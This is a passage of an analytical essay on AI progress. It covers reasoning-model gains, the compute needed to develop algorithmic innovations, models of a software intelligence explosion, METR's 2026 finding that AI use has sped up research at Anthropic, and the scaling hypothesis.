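Reasoning models are the best recent test, because OpenAI and Anthropic have now published data from before and after the change. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who also led the 2020 work on scaling laws, released his company's pretraining losses in response to OpenAI's. His post is part of a debate about whether developers should agree to limit loss. He compared loss with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The figures for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports them, are:

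| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, so pretraining cannot explain the 15.5-point gap between their scores. The gain came from reinforcement learning and from the longer answers it taught the model to write. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The largest rise came with 3.7, the company's first reasoning model.

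GPT-4.5, which did not use the new method, allows a rough estimate of the jump's size. It took roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whose loss is close to GPT-4o's, and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points, then a 15.5-point gain is equivalent to about a 35-fold increase. That is two years of algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, or a little over three years at threefold. The estimate rests on one pair of models, and GPT-4.5 also had newer methods and data. Anson Ho estimates a factor of about ten for reasoning models, which would make the jump smaller. Reasoning models were therefore at most a borderline jump in efficiency. They also looked more sudden to people outside OpenAI than they were, because the company had been working on them for more than a year.

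#### How much of the gain came from longer answers

Part of the gain also requires extra computation for every answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued this in October 2025 by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.6, which he assumed was the model that 3.7 was built from. He plotted the reasoning model's test scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and found that they rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of that number. The older model's distance below that line is the improvement at an equal number of tokens, and the rest of the gain comes from writing more tokens.

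| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad-style mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning model produced up to 30 times as much text. A jump in capability that depends on answers this long greatly reduces the run-time overhang, because the same hardware produces fewer answers. The cluster in the earlier example could run about 116,000 copies of a model at once, but if each answer took 30 times as many tokens, those copies would produce only as many answers as about 3,900 copies giving short ones.

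Ord's split is less clear-cut than the percentages suggest. The older model could not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because its successor learned to use the extra length through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's researchers had divided the credit about equally between the training and the extra length, though they noted that even with its thinking turned off, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the older one.

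*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a post from Redwood Research, disputes the idea that rising costs per answer explain most of the recent progress. A commenter suggests checking whether the cost of running models on a set of tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, a growing share of the progress comes from spending more on inference compute.

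#### A step up, followed by faster progress

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up on four measures. The first two, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon, were general. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The third measure combined several mathematics tests. The fourth was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools.

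The researchers fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the data up to a certain date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress in superconductors changed in a similar way in 1987, though far more sharply.

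WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its rules give models little chance to use the skills that developers had been training, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works especially well. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in a single step.

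The time horizon's growth has sped up enough to see without a statistical test. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the evaluation group METR first found the horizon doubling every 7 months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. On models from 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every 3.5 months, or grew more than tenfold a year.

The acceleration came at different times for different companies, according to a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. The more common explanation is that AI agents had begun to speed up research. If he is right, the advance was sudden at each company but took more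 than a year to spread between the two leaders.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a much sharper break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss would fall by 0.117 in the nine months to November, more than five years of progress at the earlier rate. That would count as a jump if "at once" can mean within nine months.

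The fall in those nine months was worth a little over two years of progress at OpenAI's average rate since GPT-3.5, about 0.05 a year, though the slow earlier rate inflates the two-year figure. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that involves no sudden insight. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the base model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then train several larger models in quick succession because it had built up chips that its earlier runs had not fully used. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, not an established fact.

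Anthropic's losses fit that explanation. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, released that autumn, reached 0.237, so among released models the rate rose by about half at most. Including an unreleased model from November, at 0.225, would roughly double the rate, still far less than OpenAI's sevenfold change. If a new insight had spread through the field in early 2026, both curves should have steepened sharply.

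The fall at Anthropic did not require giant training runs. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan attributes most recent gains in capability to better algorithms. This is strong evidence that better algorithms can greatly improve a company's models even when training compute is limited, but the gains came over several models rather than in one leap.

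OpenAI's index scores sped up less than the fall in its loss would suggest. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from METR's researchers, which is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model with a much better base but less skill at using long answers would improve a lot on loss and only moderately on benchmarks. The loss figures are also in doubt, because OpenAI tests on a fairly small set of text from its own code and may have changed how it splits text into tokens between models. A jump on one measure therefore needs confirmation from another before it is treated as a jump in AI as a whole.

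### A rush of mathematical results

Pachocki describes a more dramatic change in the models' abilities. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to appear one after another in a company chat thread. Pachocki, who had worked in a related field, found this surreal.

This jump in capability could have come from a small gain in the model's underlying skill. A proof with one wrong step fails, so a small gain in reliability can greatly raise the success rate. If a proof takes 100 steps and the model has to get every one right, it succeeds 0.6 percent of the time at 95 percent reliability per step and 37 percent of the time at 99 percent. The model would then solve many problems of similar difficulty within a short period. The change also coincided with a switch from one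 model to another, and any intermediate models might have solved some of the problems.

Pachocki bases his forecast of an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027 on this experience. AI systems had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models, although automation explains only a small part of the acceleration in 2026. Such an avalanche would satisfy the premise even if no single advance were very large, because dozens of ordinary advances within a few months could add up to several years of progress.

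He partly concedes a weakness in the comparison with mathematics. A mathematician or a proof checker can confirm a proof without running experiments, but an idea for pretraining has to be tested in a training run, and gains in small runs can shrink in larger ones. Whether the avalanche happens therefore depends partly on how much compute those tests take. Still, the forecaster has watched one such rush from the inside, and AI could speed up research just by proposing good ideas faster.

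Pachocki also expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. If loss keeps falling at the rate since February 2026, it would reach 0.70 in about five months, even without another jump in efficiency. At the earlier rate, it would take almost three years.

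### The odds of a breakthrough

Few forecasters have put a yearly probability on a breakthrough. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also worked on the AI Impacts study, suggested about 8 percent a year. He meant a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman AI programmers within a year or two, once developers had scaled it up and refined it. His examples were models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, and models that keep learning while people use them. If the probability stays at 8 percent, the chance of at least one such breakthrough is 34 percent over five years and 57 percent over ten.

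The record of other technologies gives a much lower figure. In the trends that AI Impacts examined up to 2020, large and robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1 percent a year, or 0.2 percent in trends that had at least one. An older forum comment, written when AI research was about 60 years old, accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history. That is equivalent to a constant chance of 0.27 percent a year over a century. According to the comment, this is compatible with a 5 percent chance of a discontinuity right around human-level AI, because the jump would have to fall in one particular part of the curve.

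The estimates differ mostly because they are for events of different sizes. The lowest figures are for advances worth more than a hundred years of earlier progress, while Kokotajlo's breakthrough would still need a year or two of further work. His 8 percent is more relevant to a jump of three to five years, although it is one person's guess. Pachocki gives no probability for his avalanche in 2027.

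## How much compute it takes to find a better algorithm

Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips that are also used to train models and serve paying customers. Premise 3 holds only if there is enough compute to try out an idea, show that it still works in large runs, and train the final model.

Inventing an algorithm, developing it and using it in a large model can happen decades apart and take very different amounts of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design to work from 1991. The Chinese company DeepSeek presented its own version in January 2024. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts DeepSeek's experiments for that version at about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would keep 55 H100s busy for 100 days. DeepSeek-V3, which uses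 the design, took 2.79 million chip-hours to train, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 25 percent of peak speed. That is about twenty times the compute used in the published experiments behind one of its main ideas.

### What 36 innovations took to develop

Barnett estimated the development compute of 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and Meta and DeepSeek had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total compute for all the models its researchers had trained. Where the paper gave enough detail, he also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips.

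The table shows seven of his estimates. The last column gives how long eight H100s would take to run the same experiments at 25 percent of their peak speed.

| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 6 hours |
| Rotary position embedding (encodes word order) | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 13 hours |
| FlashAttention (computes attention faster on a GPU) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 4 days |
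| Grouped-query attention (saves memory) | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 11 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 23 months |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6 years |

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to find. Most of these speed up a calculation without changing its result, such as by splitting a model across many chips, so a short test is enough to show that they work. The test can still require a lot of hardware. In 2021, researchers tested one such scheme on chips with a combined peak speed of about 480 H100s.

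For the other 27, the compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year, while the computing speed that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers must have been spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028, excluding those that need almost no computation, will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Few universities could afford that much, but a leading AI company easily could.

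The totals leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and most later work to confirm that an innovation works at scale. They also exclude post-training and anything that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed in secret. Barnett therefore treats them as a lower limit on the compute researchers used. The researchers could have needed less than these totals, because with fewer chips they would probably have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

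A large company could do this research even if most projects failed. With 100,000 H100s, it can perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, enough for about 2,000 projects the size of Chinchilla's. If only one project in a hundred succeeded, the company would still have about twenty successes. A laboratory with eight H100s would need more than 3,000 years to run the same experiments.

### Whether the cheap half matters

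Barnett used the catalogue to estimate how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. A cap might limit the operations a developer may perform in a given period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month, or the hardware it may own. He found that capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

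The result for hardware is less certain than the one for operations because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure, and six of the seven innovations that took the most compute lack one. A hardware cap also doesn't stop researchers from running the same chips for longer. As the table shows, having to do so would have made little difference for the transformer but would have delayed multi-token prediction by years.

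A strict cap on compute would still have allowed some very valuable innovations, including the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with most of the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023, and it was one of the least compute-intensive entries in the catalogue. The experiments behind the Chinchilla correction, the second-largest source of gains, took about 2,600 times as much compute, so the cap would have blocked them, at least as researchers ran them.

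Of the 36 innovations, 18 took less than 10^21 FLOP. These are mostly the older ones, and none dates from 2024. Of the eight innovations from 2024, seven took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A cap at GPT-2's level would therefore have interfered with recent research much more than with the 36 innovations overall.

The change has two plausible explanations, with opposite implications. Researchers may have used up the ideas whose benefits show up in small runs. Or they may have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips, in which case a shortage would push them back to methods that need less compute. Barnett thinks a strict cap could even steer research towards innovations that take little compute to develop and are most useful in small training runs. We can't tell from the catalogue which explanation is right, because it covers a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute.

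It also covers only improvements to large transformers, and a different kind of algorithm might take much less compute to test. If the brain is a good guide, a full training run for human-level AI could take about 10^24 FLOP. The company with 100,000 H100s could then do about 200 full runs in 100 days, instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. Researchers could search for the final system more easily if existing hardware could train it many times over.

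### Advances that pay off only in large runs

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish compute-independent advances, which help about equally in small and large runs, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the run is large. This distinction underlies the idea of scale-dependent innovation. They measured the value of an advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the same ratio as algorithmic efficiency.

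From published results, they estimated the gains of seven advances. They put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50, because the large version matched a group of older translation models that had taken about fifty times as much compute. They estimated 7 to 11 for mixture of experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances had much smaller gains. Rotary position embedding had a gain of 1.7, as did layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. FlashAttention saved no operations but made attention two to four times as fast.

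Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the most valuable advances tend to be compute-dependent, but they picked only seven advances to study, all of them already famous. Some of their estimates are also rough. For example, the upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with those used to train a Llama model, and the two models differed in many other ways.

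They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, using a simple public program called nanoGPT. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full run. To calculate the gain from a change, they divided the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss by the number the changed model took to reach the same loss. If the changed model never reached that loss, they compared how many steps each model took to reach a higher loss that both had reached.

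| Change to the baseline | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention were harmful in the smaller model and roughly neutral in the larger one, as one would expect if they are compute-dependent. The paper's loss figures suggest that the improvement was greater than this, because both changes reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which should give a gain of at least 1.

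The results for the other changes fit the theory less well. The combined gain from the three supposedly compute-independent advances fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. These advances may still help much larger models, since developers still use them or similar methods, but testing two such similar sizes can't show that their benefit is independent of scale. The researchers could not afford large runs, so they did not test a mixture of experts, and both models they trained were transformers.

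A compute-dependent advance can still take little compute to discover, because Sanderson and colleagues classify advances by the scale at which the benefit appears. The transformer, for example, came out of experiments that one H100 could repeat in two days. The difficulty is recognizing which ideas will matter. A laboratory that tried sparse attention only at 50 million parameters would have seen the required compute nearly double and might have dropped the idea. Some ideas that researchers published and abandoned may therefore work well at scale, and the companies with the most chips are best placed to check.

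### A loop of AI improving AI

AI systems could also bring rapid gains on fixed hardware without any single large discovery. If they can do the work of AI researchers, each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI systems, which then find further improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call this loop a "software intelligence explosion" when it keeps speeding up without additional hardware.

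They illustrate it with a simple model. At first, the hardware can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If the doubling after that takes four and a half papers, four researchers need about five weeks. If this pattern continues, progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop it at some point.

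If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the loop slows down, because the number of researchers only doubles each time. The second doubling takes six papers and three months, and the third takes eighteen papers and four and a half months.

The parameter r summarizes this contest. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far, and researchers usually estimate it as

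r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) ÷ (growth rate of research input)

One doubling of efficiency requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the doubled workforce gets through the research twice as fast, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is exactly 1 when r is 1. Above that value each doubling is shorter than the last, and below it each is longer. Suppose the first doubling takes one month, or about 30.4 days. With an r of 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even the second case would make software about 30 times as efficient within a year, which Eth and Davidson compare to the current yearly growth from hardware, spending and software combined.

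For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4, measuring input by the number of researchers. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised the figure for AI to between 1 and 4 because these estimates leave out post-training and new capabilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are judgements, and either is large enough to move the estimate across 1.

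### Whether the loop can run on fixed hardware

The main reason for lowering r is that the number of chips for experiments grew quickly over the years the data covers. An estimate that counts only researchers attributes to them discoveries that also depended on more chips. If the hardware had stayed the same, the researchers might have found much less.

An equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shows how much this could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to relate the speed of software progress to research labour and to the compute available for research:

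progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If compute for research stays fixed, doubling the labour makes progress 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast. The loop then accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency takes less than 1.46 times as much research as the last. This means r, the return on labour and compute together, must be above about 1.8. The estimate for image recognition is below that threshold, but the upper part of Eth and Davidson's range before their cut is above it.

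However, better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that if a laptop could train a system like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that level. Effective research compute would then grow along with labour, and the threshold for r would fall back towards 1. But this helps only if experiments at a fixed level of capability stay informative. If researchers can learn about the next system only from runs close to the largest the hardware allows, greater efficiency lets them train more capable systems but doesn't let them do more runs.

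There is some evidence that small experiments are enough to find better algorithms. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also check experiments for errors before running them and stop them once the result was clear. They could spend more time on prompting and on the software around a model, which take little compute to test. However, Eth and Davidson acknowledge that growth in compute may have kept opening up new ideas that work only at the new scale. If hardware stayed fixed, no more of these ideas would open up, and the remaining ideas would become harder to find.

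Training time could also slow the loop. Leading models train for months, and developers can't use even a much better method until the next run. They could use part of each gain to shorten training. A method 30 times as efficient could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for training a more capable model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it, though that depends on efficiency improving fast enough to allow both shorter training and more capable models.

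#### How scale dependence distorts r

Scale-dependent innovations can make r look too high, because part of the measured gain comes from the larger runs that follow a discovery. Davidson argued in November 2026 that the size of this bias depends on how often a company measures its progress. In his example, which again uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain.

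During a software intelligence explosion, the company couldn't have tripled its compute. It would be fairer to train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP and measure how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5. Since r depends on the growth rate, we compare the logarithms of the two gains, and the correction lowers r by 24 percent. An estimate of 1.4 would drop to about 1.07, and one of 1.2 to 0.91, which is below the threshold.

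Davidson thinks the real effect is small because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, and older innovations that benefit from scale appear on both sides of the comparison. He asks companies to publish the data that would confirm this.

His defence works better for companies' private figures than for the public estimates of r. The figure of 1.4 for image recognition comes from data covering a decade in which training runs grew enormously. The bias in the public estimates could be large, and nobody outside the companies has the data to correct it.

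### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

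METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the main result, that scores have since grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

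The result depends partly on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that an earlier calculation without them gave 1.7. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

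The index also mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes, with substantial uncertainty, about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

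Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR saw most of the data it had asked for, although Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and it was free to publish its overall conclusions. The finding that progress sped up therefore deserves considerable weight, though the 80 percent figure deserves less.

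Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic already has.

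### How much of the speed-up came from chips

METR's statement is about training compute, so the chips that run experiments could still have played a role. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more compute, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. Counting that extra compute separately, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

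Greenblatt's equation gives a rough idea of why. If labour and compute for research grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Labour supplied by AI would then account for 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent. Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company probably increased its research compute.

Anthropic's employees report much larger figures. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. In July, Thomas Kwa had argued in one of METR's *Notes* that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day implies more than a twofold gain for individual researchers. By the same equation, labour would have to grow by a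 factor of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, for progress to double with no extra compute for research. Individual output could therefore rise a lot while the company's rate of progress rises much less.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what the findings imply for a loop on fixed hardware. He had underestimated how much useful research labour a moderate rise in capability brings. He also thinks a doubling driven by labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would hold research back. That conclusion is weaker if Tadepalli is right that compute for research also grew. Davidson accepts that a shortage could still set in later, and that progress could slow sharply if many new algorithms work only at larger scales.

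METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It is not confident in this, because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times during the assessment. The finding concerns a company whose stock of chips keeps growing, so it supports premise 3 for a leading developer in its present position but does not show how fast that developer would progress if chip deliveries stopped.

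## What a breakthrough would do to the scaling hypothesis

People who expect larger training runs to bring AI to human level and beyond usually rely on the scaling hypothesis. The hypothesis has two main sources, which support different claims.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers often build human knowledge into their programs instead. This helps at first, but then progress stalls and a method with less built-in knowledge and more computation overtakes it. In chess, a program based on deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed programs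 that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton doesn't say that researchers already have the right method. In his examples, a new approach replaces an established one, so they are also examples of breakthroughs. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the head of Anthropic, Patel describes Sutton as unconvinced by language models.

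In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had learned new kinds of task mainly because it was so large. The "strong" version of the hypothesis is that once researchers have one design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern attributed a "weak" version to DeepMind, which in his view expected to need many more algorithms and saw compute as a tool for finding them.

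These ideas contain three claims:

- (a) For a given method, performance improves predictably with compute.
- (b) Scaling known methods is enough for transformative AI.
- (c) Compute is the best guide to when transformative AI comes and who builds it.

Claim (a) is the easiest to test. From the published scaling law, Gwern calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower its loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but he said he didn't know what such a model would be able to do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the larger claim is unfalsifiable because it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. Claim (b) has a similar problem, because if a very large model falls short, a supporter can always say it should have been larger.

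### What would survive a breakthrough

A scaling law describes one method, so a better algorithm would not refute claim (a). LSTMs still follow the power law that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to them, years after developers moved to the transformer. The new algorithm would presumably have its own scaling law, but researchers would have to train systems of several sizes before they could use it to predict anything.

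Reinforcement learning already shows that a FLOP spent on one training method can produce something quite different from a FLOP spent on another, even if both scaling curves are smooth. Amodei told Patel that results on many reinforcement-learning tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, much as they do in pretraining. But Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) calculates that reinforcement learning gives the model far less to learn from. Late in pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. On a task that the model can only pass or fail, it gets at most 1 bit per attempt, and an attempt may take 10,000 tokens or, for the longest tasks, a million. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning may therefore produce deep skill in the areas developers choose and less breadth elsewhere. The bit counts are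 upper limits on learning, and partial credit could raise them.

A breakthrough could make claim (b) irrelevant even if the claim is true. Gwern thinks that recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, would probably have worked too with enough compute, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. He may be right, but no company will use hundreds of times as much compute to find out. Today's methods could end up in the same position. Suppose they would reach transformative AI in four years with 10^29 FLOP, but somebody finds an algorithm that gets there next year with 10^26. Nobody would then do the larger run, and a forecaster who had relied on claim (b) would have predicted transformative AI three years too late, even though the claim was correct.

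A breakthrough would weaken claim (c) most. The date would move even if the supply of chips stayed the same, and the company that found the algorithm might not be the one with the most hardware. Even GPT-3 fits this claim badly. It took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which Gwern notes was only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a system DeepMind built in 2017. DeepMind and Google had the hardware, money and staff to train a model like GPT-3, but Gwern thinks they lacked the conviction that it would work.

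### Who thinks scaling is enough

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), accepts claim (a) but doubts claim (b). In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to "the age of research again, just with big computers". He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he didn't believe it would transform everything. Days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

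Sutskever thinks AI models lack the ability to generalize. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably. Evolution could explain why they are so good at seeing and moving, but their ancestors had no use for mathematics or programming, so he infers that people have a better learning algorithm. He allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case matching them would take more hardware.

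He also expects wider use of value functions, which estimate how well a task is going before it is finished. Without one, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives any grade. Sutskever thinks a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. Value functions would therefore bring an ordinary gain in efficiency, the kind that A measures. Fixing poor generalization might bring a much larger gain, but he declines to discuss his ideas for doing so.

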